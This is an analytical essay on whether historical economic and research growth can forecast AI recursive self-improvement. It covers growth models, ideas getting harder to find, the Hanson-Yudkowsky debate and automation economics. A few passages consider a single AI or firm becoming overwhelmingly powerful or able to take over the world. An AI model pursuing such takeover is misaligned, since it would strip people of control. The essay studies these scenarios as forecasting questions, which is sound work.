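# Why the human pattern of scientific and economic progress may be a poor guide to AI self-improvement

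## How human science and economies have grown

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Forecasts of how fast it could go often start from the history of human growth in knowledge, technology and output. In the richest economies that growth has been steady and fairly slow, even as the number of researchers multiplied. Whether AI progress should follow a similar path depends on which features of that history come from discovery itself and which come from human researchers. If ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking, AI researchers will run into the same difficulty. But if growth is slow because people have few children, need two decades of schooling, and most of what they know is lost when they die, a forecast based on human history could be badly wrong.

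### The long record of output

Economists usually track growth through gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. US GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021). At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises roughly twentyfold in 150. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers all arrived during that time. In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy remarked that it would be hard to spot any of them on a chart of the growth rate.

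Over a longer span, growth has accelerated. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output over two million years as a handful of "growth modes", each a period of growth at a constant rate that ends when a faster mode takes over. He fitted the series in two ways. One adds the modes together, and the other blends them with a formula that allows each changeover to be abrupt or gradual.

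| Mode | Doubling time of output, modes added | Doubling time of output, modes blended |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 58 years from about 1730, then 15 years from about 1903 | 6.3 years |

In the blended version, which Hanson preferred, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode brought a similar jump, world output would double every week or two. Two changeovers are weak evidence for such a forecast, and one of the jumps depends on a rate that nobody has observed. The 6.3-year doubling time is the rate the fitted curve was approaching. World output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to figures in David Roodman's essay for the funder Open Philanthropy. With the 15-year doubling time from the simpler fit, industry grew about 60 times faster than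 farming, which is still a very large jump.

On a rival reading, growth had no separate modes and simply kept speeding up. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0, which took about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still. Hanson's modes fit the data much more closely than a single accelerating curve (an average error of 1.7 percent against 10), but they also have more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. Both readings rest on weak data. No records of output exist for most of the period, so the series consists of population guesses multiplied by a roughly constant income per head. In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had published a statistical model of the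 same history conceded that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

Both readings agree that growth sped up enormously over the long run and stopped speeding up at some point in the twentieth century. Better brains cannot explain the acceleration, because anatomically modern humans have existed for some 200,000 years and, according to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, their technology advanced extremely slowly for nearly all of that time. But the number of humans did grow over that period.

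### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer turned that observation into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The model starts from a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers or a million will use it. If each person has some small, fixed chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.

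The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, when technology improved, people had more surviving children until income per head fell back to its old level. Kremer put the share of land in production at about one third, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people. Those additional people have ideas of their own, which support a still larger population. The model predicts that the growth rate of population will rise in proportion to population, so doubling the population doubles the rate. Ordinary exponential growth, such as compound interest, keeps the same rate however large the total becomes.

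Kremer's population table fits this surprisingly well. It starts in 1 million BC with 125,000 early humans, growing by about 0.0003 percent a year. The population was 170 million in the year 1 and 900 million in 1800, and growth peaked at 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth. Errors in the ancient population figures could be a problem, but random errors would tend to hide the pattern. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania before Europeans arrived. The larger societies had advanced further, as we would expect if people are the source of ideas.

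The feedback loop between population and technology later broke down. Kremer's fitted line implies that the 1980 population of 4.45 billion should have been growing by about 2.3 percent a year, but it was growing by 1.8 percent. His explanation is that people can reproduce only so fast. Once technology improved faster than population could grow to match, the extra output no longer went entirely to supporting more people, and income per person began to rise. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because higher wages meant they gave up more income for time spent raising them. In 1960, the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extended the older pattern and concluded (presumably in jest, Kremer thought) that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth was already slowing by the 1970s.

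Economic growth stopped accelerating because people stopped using additional output to raise more children. This is the clearest historical case of a limit set by the people making discoveries rather than by the ideas themselves. *Historical economic growth trends*, from the research group AI Impacts, notes that economic doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility. That constraint might loosen if machines could do the work of people.

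### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

If Kremer's simplest equation were the whole story, growth should still have sped up after birth rates fell, because the number of researchers went on rising. In the industrial economies it did not. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, used that mismatch against the leading models of the day, in which a larger research effort always meant faster growth, and proposed a modified equation. In the notation of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, it reads:

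dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it improves per unit of time. L is the quantity of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people do research at the same moment. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the improvements. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below one and doubling them achieves less. The exponent β (beta) describes how the work changes as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A makes its role easier to see:

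growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

When β is zero, the level of technology does not affect its growth rate, so a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. When β is positive, each advance raises the denominator, so the same number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

Suppose, for example, that λ and β both equal one, and that units are chosen so that 1,000 researchers produce 2 percent growth when A is 1.

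| Level of technology (A) | Growth with 1,000 researchers | Researchers needed for 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% a year | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1% a year | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.5% a year | 4,000 |
| 8 | 0.25% a year | 8,000 |

A fixed team of 1,000 needs 50 years for the first doubling, 100 for the second and 200 for the third. To keep doubling technology every 35 years, the team itself has to double every 35 years. With β at 2, it has to quadruple every 35 years, from 1,000 to 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000, as the last column shows. In general, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times that of the research workforce. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero without reaching it.

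In the very long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the number of people, so Jones's equation ties economic growth to population growth. Fertility in rich countries is already below replacement level, and in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones concluded that living standards would stagnate if the world population shrank for good.

The United States sustained steady 2 percent growth largely by drawing on sources that run out. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones attributed only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth. More than 80 percent came from longer schooling, moving people into work that better suited their talents, and putting a larger share of the world's workers into research. None of these can increase forever; the share of workers in research, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent. The steady growth was therefore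 partly the result of one-off gains that happened to follow one another closely.

### Chips, crops and medicines

The equation shows what would follow if β were positive, but finding out whether β is positive takes data on research effort as well as on results. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). For fields with a clear measure of progress, the paper divides that measure's yearly growth rate by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. The result is research productivity, or percentage progress per researcher. It would stay level if ideas were no harder to find than before.

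Research productivity fell in nearly every area the study examined. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry kept to that pace for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 percent a year. For corn and soybeans, measured by yield per acre, it fell by 4 to 10 percent a year, depending on the crop and on how broadly one counts the research. In medicine, where one measure was the number of new drugs US regulators approved, it fell by about 3.5 percent a year. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by about 5 percent a year since the 1930s. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar result.

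Whether progress has become harder depends on how it is measured. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series questioned why a constant percentage gain should be the benchmark. The objection has some merit. By that measure, going from two thousand transistors to four thousand is the same amount of progress as going from one billion to two billion, yet it would be odd if the second step took no more people than the first. But the percentage measure correctly captures how much effort it takes to sustain exponential growth, which is the quantity needed for a forecast.

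The rate at which ideas get harder to find also varies a great deal between fields. Chip density doubled some twenty times over the period, while the research workforce doubled a little more than four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers, or a β of roughly 0.2 if λ is one. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a β of around 3, so one doubling of productivity takes about three doublings of research effort. A forecaster who wants to apply the human record to AI therefore has to choose which field's rate to use, or else measure AI research directly.

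### When growth feeds itself

Economists measure feedback with elasticities, which provide a common measure for comparing an economy of farmers with a company full of AI researchers. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 percent more fertiliser gives 0.3 percent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is 0.3. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the existing level of technology is 1 − β.

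Cunningham and colleagues sort growth into three kinds, based on how much the flow of new improvements rises when technology rises by 1 percent and nobody adds researchers or other outside inputs. If the flow rises by less than 1 percent, growth slows. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, growth stays constant. If it rises by more than 1 percent, each advance makes the next proportional advance come sooner, and the result is self-sustaining acceleration. For AI, the term means progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

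When there are several feedback loops, their strengths add up, and the strength of a loop with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it. Kremer found that a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6 would account for both the long acceleration and the steady growth of modern times. In the Malthusian era, 1 percent better technology supported 3 percent more people, who raised the flow of ideas by 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 percent. The direct effect of better technology added another 0.4 percent. The total elasticity was therefore about 4, far above the threshold, and growth accelerated. Without the link from technology to population, only the 0.4 remains, and growth needs a rising number of researchers from outside to continue.

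The same equation for discovery can thus produce either kind of history, depending on whether output leads to more researchers. This result is suggestive but should carry only moderate weight, because Kremer chose two exponents to match two facts, which almost guaranteed a good fit. In the chip and crop data, ideas also got harder to find, and progress stayed steady only because the research workforce grew.

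RSI would add another loop of the same type, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI discovers better algorithms faster. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers have used "RSI" in several senses. Some treat it as equivalent to an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid, self-driven growth in AI capability, though Cunningham and colleagues keep that phrase for growth without limit in finite time. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic above shows that "unquestionably" is too strong, because a loop can run without any human help and still be too weak to keep growth from slowing down.

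### Limits that may be human

Several features of the human record could belong either to discovery itself or to the people who have done it so far:

- The supply of researchers grows only as fast as birth rates, schooling and the share of people in research allow.
- Researchers today work with much the same brain as the foragers whose tools hardly changed for tens of thousands of years.
- Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, at a pace that differs widely between fields.
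- Experiments cost money and equipment as well as thought, so additional researchers may end up waiting for a laboratory.
- Each round of improvement is slow, because people have to learn a new method and build it into their tools before it helps them find the next one.
- Some steps cannot be hurried: a crop needs a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the patients.

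## When a past trend stops being a guide

If some of these limits are specific to people, forecasters have to decide how much of the historical trend will continue once machines do the research. Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks in late 2008, in blog posts that make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself so fast that it outpaces everything else.

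Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and neither expected growth to stay at 2 percent. Based on earlier jumps in growth, Hanson thought the economy might double every week to every month once it did. They disagreed most about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Much of that gap came from disagreement about what to rely on when forecasting an event with no close precedent.

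### Testing ideas on familiar ground

Hanson's rule was "test near, apply far". He preferred concepts that had already proved useful on familiar cases, because new theories are easy to invent and a theory about distant events can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. For AI, he took his concepts from research on innovation and economic growth, where hundreds of people had spent decades checking models against data. In those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were each a sudden rise in the growth rate, and machine intelligence would be another. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

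Hanson applied the same rule to self-improvement. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better ones, and he foresaw what they would look like long before almost anyone else. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that building a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

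For similar reasons, Hanson expected the gains from AI to be spread over many parties. The first form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, helped by shared standards. If competitors can copy most of what a leader discovers, the leader cannot get far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart failed because Engelbart's feedback loop was weak. Better tools made his engineers a little faster, but the extra speed produced few further tools. In economic terms, the elasticity around the loop was far below one. Engelbart's failure is therefore poor evidence about a loop in which machines do the engineering, though it is good evidence that someone can build a feedback loop, understand it well and still get ordinary growth.

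### A trend lasts as long as its causes

Psychologists call Hanson's general approach the "outside view". People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's shopping in detail, because the details make them optimistic. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted that the outside view works for shopping and for software projects that resemble earlier ones, but denied that it works when the process behind a trend changes.

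He borrowed the argument from macroeconomics, where it is called the Lucas critique after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the curve came from a period when the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped restraining it in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. By the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. Lucas concluded that economists should predict a policy's effects by modeling the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

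Yudkowsky objected to a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that extended Moore's law past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain, with no change in the doubling time. Kurzweil replied on the spot that machine superintelligence would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers think, run experiments and build things. An engineer who thought a million times faster would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be very odd if the next generation of chips still took 18 months.

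When engineers know every part of a system precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket, they can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. When a project resembles many earlier ones, the outside view does better. For events with new causes, Yudkowsky recommended his own method, the "weak inside view", which means tracing the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, on points where the evidence strongly favors one side. This method could support the conclusion that progress should speed up here, but not a particular doubling time.

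The population trend that von Foerster extended broke when its causes changed, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but growth fell below the trend. If the causes of growth are about to change, we have reason to distrust the old rate, but we need further argument to show whether the new rate will be higher.

### Chip designers who run on their own chips

The best-known illustration of Yudkowsky's argument supplies part of that further argument. Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months, and that the designers are themselves software running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes them 18 months. They then move onto the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take 9 calendar months, and the round after that takes 4.5 months.

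| Doubling | Speed of the designers | Calendar months it takes | Total months so far | Total for human designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 2× | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| 3rd | 4× | 4.5 | 31.5 | 54 |
| 4th | 8× | 2.25 | 33.75 | 72 |
| 10th | 512× | 0.035 (about a day) | 35.96 | 180 |

Each round takes half as long as the one before, so the total can never pass 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months, however many doublings there are. Human designers would manage two doublings in that time. Yudkowsky also put the idea as a differential equation. If y is the working time the designers have experienced, in months, the equation becomes:

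dy/dt = 2^(y/18)

The right-hand side is the speed of the chips the designers have built so far, which is also the speed at which they now run. The solution reaches infinity after about 26 months rather than 36, because the designers benefit from every small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

Yudkowsky had made a version of this argument before the debate. Hanson's mailing-list reply *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (November 1996) quoted it: computing power doubles every two years and becomes infinite after four. Hanson objected that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that computing power would double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the sped-up researchers experience them.

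The second objection is that the whole sum depends on the assumption that every step speeds up along with the thinking. Chipmaking also takes factories, laboratory tests, suppliers and customers. Yudkowsky acknowledged this assumption. In his scenario, robots and sensors improve at the same pace as the chips, the buyers and investors run on the chips too, and no physical limit gets in the way. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to show what a strong feedback loop looks like.

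If the assumption is relaxed, speed no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose 6 of the 18 months go on construction and physical tests that nobody can speed up. The first four doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and no later one takes less than 6. Ten doublings take about seven years, which is still less than half the fifteen that human designers would need.

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas changes this example less than one might expect. Yudkowsky's sum assumes the historical pace of Moore's law, which the industry kept up only by hiring more and more researchers. With a fixed number of designers, and the β of roughly 0.2 that the chip data imply, each doubling would take about 57 percent as long as the one before, and the limit would move from 36 months to about 42. Each doubling would take longer than the last only if β were above one. Yudkowsky also considered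 a ten-year gap in which chips did not improve at all. Designers running a thousand times faster than people would get through it in under four days.

Chip engineers already use computers without any such explosion. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, or taking away the last ten years of progress, would shift the 18-month doubling time by about a month. Faster computers speed up only the part of the engineers' work that depends on computing speed. But if the designers themselves ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster.

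### What the record can settle

The historical record that Hanson advises trusting does not show steady growth. He said that human history is the strongest evidence for long periods of accelerating growth, though he thought the acceleration had come in three sudden jumps.

Choosing which part of the record to extend is difficult. Kurzweil extended Moore's law, and Hanson extended his series of growth modes. A participant in another online discussion classed the whole subject with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky took this spread of answers as a sign that the new case differs from the old ones more than the old cases differ from each other. He also found that such disputes don't get resolved, because each side keeps its own reference class, whereas people who disagree about causes can look for evidence on each cause.

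Causal stories have the opposite weakness, because too many of them fit the data. Yudkowsky admitted that the same chip data are consistent with progress that depends on the calendar, on rising investment, or on the hours that engineers spend thinking. Hanson illustrated the problem with a parody of a business plan. A company tells investors that its models of demand fall into two groups. If the slow group is right, the investors lose most of a million dollars, and if the fast group is right, they make billions, so the investment is worthwhile even if the fast group has only a 0.1 percent chance of being right. But hardly any million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Being able to write down a model of explosive growth is little evidence that such growth will happen. Standard growth theory includes many feedback loops, yet few nations or species ever grow a thousandfold.

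Yudkowsky pointed out a gap in Hanson's rule by asking how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas they had been able to test beforehand. Hanson agreed that such a forecaster might well have lacked the evidence to make a decent forecast. Hanson's formal model of an economy with machine workers also left out minds that think faster or better than people. When Yudkowsky objected, Hanson replied, correctly, that every model has to neglect important factors. But Yudkowsky was right that if all the neglected factors would raise growth, the forecast will be too low.

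In practice, each method depends on the other. A causal explanation can be tested once someone measures the inputs it refers to. After Bloom and colleagues estimated the research effort behind Moore's law, for instance, nobody could reasonably attribute the trend to constant effort.

### Who has to prove what

The philosopher David Thorstad relies heavily on that finding in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues that people who predict explosive growth carry a burden of proof and have not met it. He is attacking the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has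 grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Thorstad argues that such growth is initially improbable, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make it credible. He then gives four reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips increased about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

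Thorstad examines two defences of the hypothesis in detail. One comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the argument confuses being intelligent with being good at designing intelligent machines.

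Bostrom's defence has more structure. He writes the growth of intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If design effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had produced a steady doubling. But effort had risen eighteenfold. I think this criticism removes the historical support for his equation.

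Thorstad's wider case is less clearly right. He argues correctly that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement, but the researchers' abilities compound over the same rounds. In the chip example above, ideas get harder to find at every step, but the loop still accelerates because the designers' speed grows faster than the difficulty. Whether returns diminish matters less than whether they diminish faster than the researchers' abilities grow.

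Before Thorstad wrote, Yudkowsky had also argued that people who expect the old trend to continue need to defend that view. If researchers become much faster and progress stays on trend, the work must have become harder by just the right amount at just the right moment, which would be a strange coincidence. This is a good reply to anyone who expects no change, but it gives much less support to the claim Thorstad disputes, that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may be no great threat to advances "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and he treats weaker claims about economic growth as a separate matter that deserves serious attention. A few years of much faster AI progress would be compatible with most of what he says.

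### Would a weaker version come first?

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had defended what he called a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

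His reasoning was mostly about incentives. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one, which will already be very valuable because developers try to make every system as useful as possible. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, another company could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits. In the same way, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should arrive before AI that is great at it.

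Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first, but saw no reason to expect them years earlier rather than days. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron sets off fissions that release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, the reaction dies away, and at 1.001 it grows exponentially, so two nearly identical piles of uranium can behave very differently. He also doubted that the weaker systems would raise economic output much, because regulation and slow adoption would hold them back. He expected growth of about 5 percent a year to continue until a sudden end.

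Yudkowsky's figures for the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, complicate the comparison. He says each neutron in that pile led to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same multiplication factor. Growth sustains itself only above the threshold, but its speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long one full round takes. Christiano could accept that AI research has a threshold and still expect progress to look fairly gradual in the years on either side of it.

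### How the 2008 predictions turned out

About fifteen years after the debate began, the essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the transcripts for predictions that events had already tested. The table gives its verdicts on the clearer ones, along with one it left open.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
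| Will AI come before software copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will an improvement in one AI project help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Does an AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Much less than Hanson thought | Yes | Unclear |

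The essay judged Hanson slightly ahead overall and credited his preference for well-tested economic ideas. Economic theory had led him to expect AI designs to converge and competitors to learn from each other's advances, and both happened. Yudkowsky's weakest predictions were about computing power. In 2008 he suggested that a mind of roughly human ability might run on a desktop computer of that year, or even one from 1996. But between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the important advances depended on it.

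Some readers judged the same evidence differently. One thought that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's output. Another agreed, and noted that developers often discard an old system and train the next from scratch. This second reader thought Yudkowsky was right to expect AI soon and in a very general form, and Hanson was right to expect computing power, heavy investment and large commercial projects to matter. A third pointed out that if a new model matches an older one ten times its size, with a tenth of the training computation, then much of the improvement comes from better algorithms.

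The evidence on the value of human knowledge changed with the type of system. Google DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any person without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected quick progress from narrow tools. The language models that followed were far more general and learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

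Yudkowsky thought events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued in 2008. Simple designs generalised widely and improved quickly when developers gave them more computing power. But he had expected rapid gains to come from self-improvement, and he conceded that capabilities had risen a great deal without it. He could now imagine AI passing human level in interesting ways through scaling alone, and perhaps staying there for a while before any intelligence explosion. His rough forecast of fast progress was thus more accurate than his explanation of what would cause it, which is the kind of error Hanson had warned about. The years up to 2023 hardly tested the central disagreement, because people still did nearly all of the research and outside investment paid for most of the added computing power.

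## Copying, speed and shared learning among AI researchers

Human researchers are slow and expensive to produce, but software researchers would not be once developers had built the first good one. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, an early list of such advantages, Sotala (2012) noted that developers could copy a digital mind, run it faster than a person thinks, and pass one copy's skills to all the others. Sotala wrote a decade before capable language models, about hypothetical minds that included software copies of human brains, so his list shows what might be possible but gives little indication of how large each advantage would be.

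### Researchers for the price of computing power

Sotala estimates that a person needs nine months of gestation and then two to three decades, depending on the job, before doing productive work. Raising a child in the United States cost more than $200,000 over the first 18 years. Preparing an AI system also takes a lot of time and money, but developers only have to do it once. After that, another copy costs only the hardware it runs on.

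In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined Google with a million AI engineers, each with the skill and judgment of its best people. Today a firm has to hire from whoever is available, and it cannot reproduce a team that works unusually well. A firm of AI workers could copy the whole team and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It could also afford to train each worker far more deeply, because the cost would be spread across thousands of copies. Patel gave only a 25 percent chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

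AI researchers could far outnumber today's human ones. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research. If models could do the work of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions of them. That number would keep growing, because chip production doubles roughly every year and better algorithms have each year more than tripled the number of models that a given set of chips can run.

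Together, those two trends would multiply the AI workforce about sixfold a year. At that rate it would grow eighteenfold in about 20 months, whereas the research effort behind Moore's law took about four decades to grow that much. In practice the workforce would probably grow more slowly, because developers use part of each efficiency gain for larger and more capable models instead of more copies of the old one.

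### Restoring the loop from output to researchers

Kremer's feedback loop between technology and population broke down once extra output no longer went into raising more children. An economy that produces 10 percent more can build 10 percent more machines, but it cannot produce 10 percent more workers. When machines do the research, extra output can buy more researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, AI and robots would bring back the old pattern, in which a larger economy leads to a larger "population".

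Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out how much of the research machines would have to do. Their model divides research into many tasks, each of which requires a person until it is automated. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The model assumes that σ is below one, so the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

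Suppose machines take over half the tasks and then automation stops. Machines become more and more plentiful, but the other tasks still need people, so progress soon depends on the number of people again. Technology gets a one-time boost and then returns to its old growth rate.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, human researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With 1,000 researchers and 100 tasks, each task has ten people. Once machines do 90 of the tasks, each of the other ten has a hundred people. Research effort on each human task keeps growing even though the number of researchers stays the same, and technology grows at a steady, permanently higher rate.

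When machines can do every task, people are no longer a bottleneck. The number of researchers then grows with output, and growth can accelerate until, in theory, output becomes infinite in finite time. Going from 99 to 100 percent automation can therefore matter more than all the earlier steps.

Even fully automating research does not guarantee that growth will accelerate, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows. Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the conditions for acceleration in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The conditions follow from Jones's equation for the growth rate of technology, L^λ / A^β. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in technology (A) eventually pays for m percent more researchers (L). The top of the fraction rises by m × λ percent and the bottom by β percent. Growth accelerates if m is greater than β/λ, which is the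 number of times research effort must double to keep growth steady each time technology doubles.

| Who does the research | Who makes the goods | Extra researchers from 1 percent better technology (m) |
|---|---|---|
| People, before industry | People | 3 percent |
| People, today | People, with machines | About zero |
| Machines | People | 1 percent |
| Machines | Machines | 20 percent |

The first row is Kremer's. In the third row, 1 percent better technology raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more machines. The last row starts the same way but sets the share of income going to land and other natural resources at 5 percent, the upper limit given in Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision. The added machines then raise output by another 0.95 percent, which pays for more machines, and the total increase in output converges on 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 percent.

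Bloom and colleagues' estimates put β/λ at about 3 for the US economy as a whole. Machines that did all the research but none of the production would fall short of that, while machines that did both would easily exceed it. In the chip industry the ratio is about 0.2, so automating the research alone would be enough, as it was for Yudkowsky's chip designers who ran on their own chips. This explains why Trammell and Korinek are somewhat confident that growth would speed up if machines could make more machines, but are much less sure what automated research would do by itself.

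*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several research fields at once. Automation can then offset diminishing returns because advances in one field make research in others more productive, and because higher output pays for more research.

The 20 percent figure depends on having both robots that can do physical work and software that can do research, and it applies only at the end of the long process of building them. It also assumes that AI researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work no more than human researchers did. The historical estimates of β/λ already include duplication among human scientists. If copies of a single model duplicate more work than humans did, the ratio will be higher for AI and the condition will be harder to meet.

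### A hundred copies or a hundred times the speed

The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers working at the same time, not to their speed. If λ is one half and nothing else slows the researchers down, output per year is the speed of each researcher multiplied by the square root of their number.

| Copies | Speed of each | Output |
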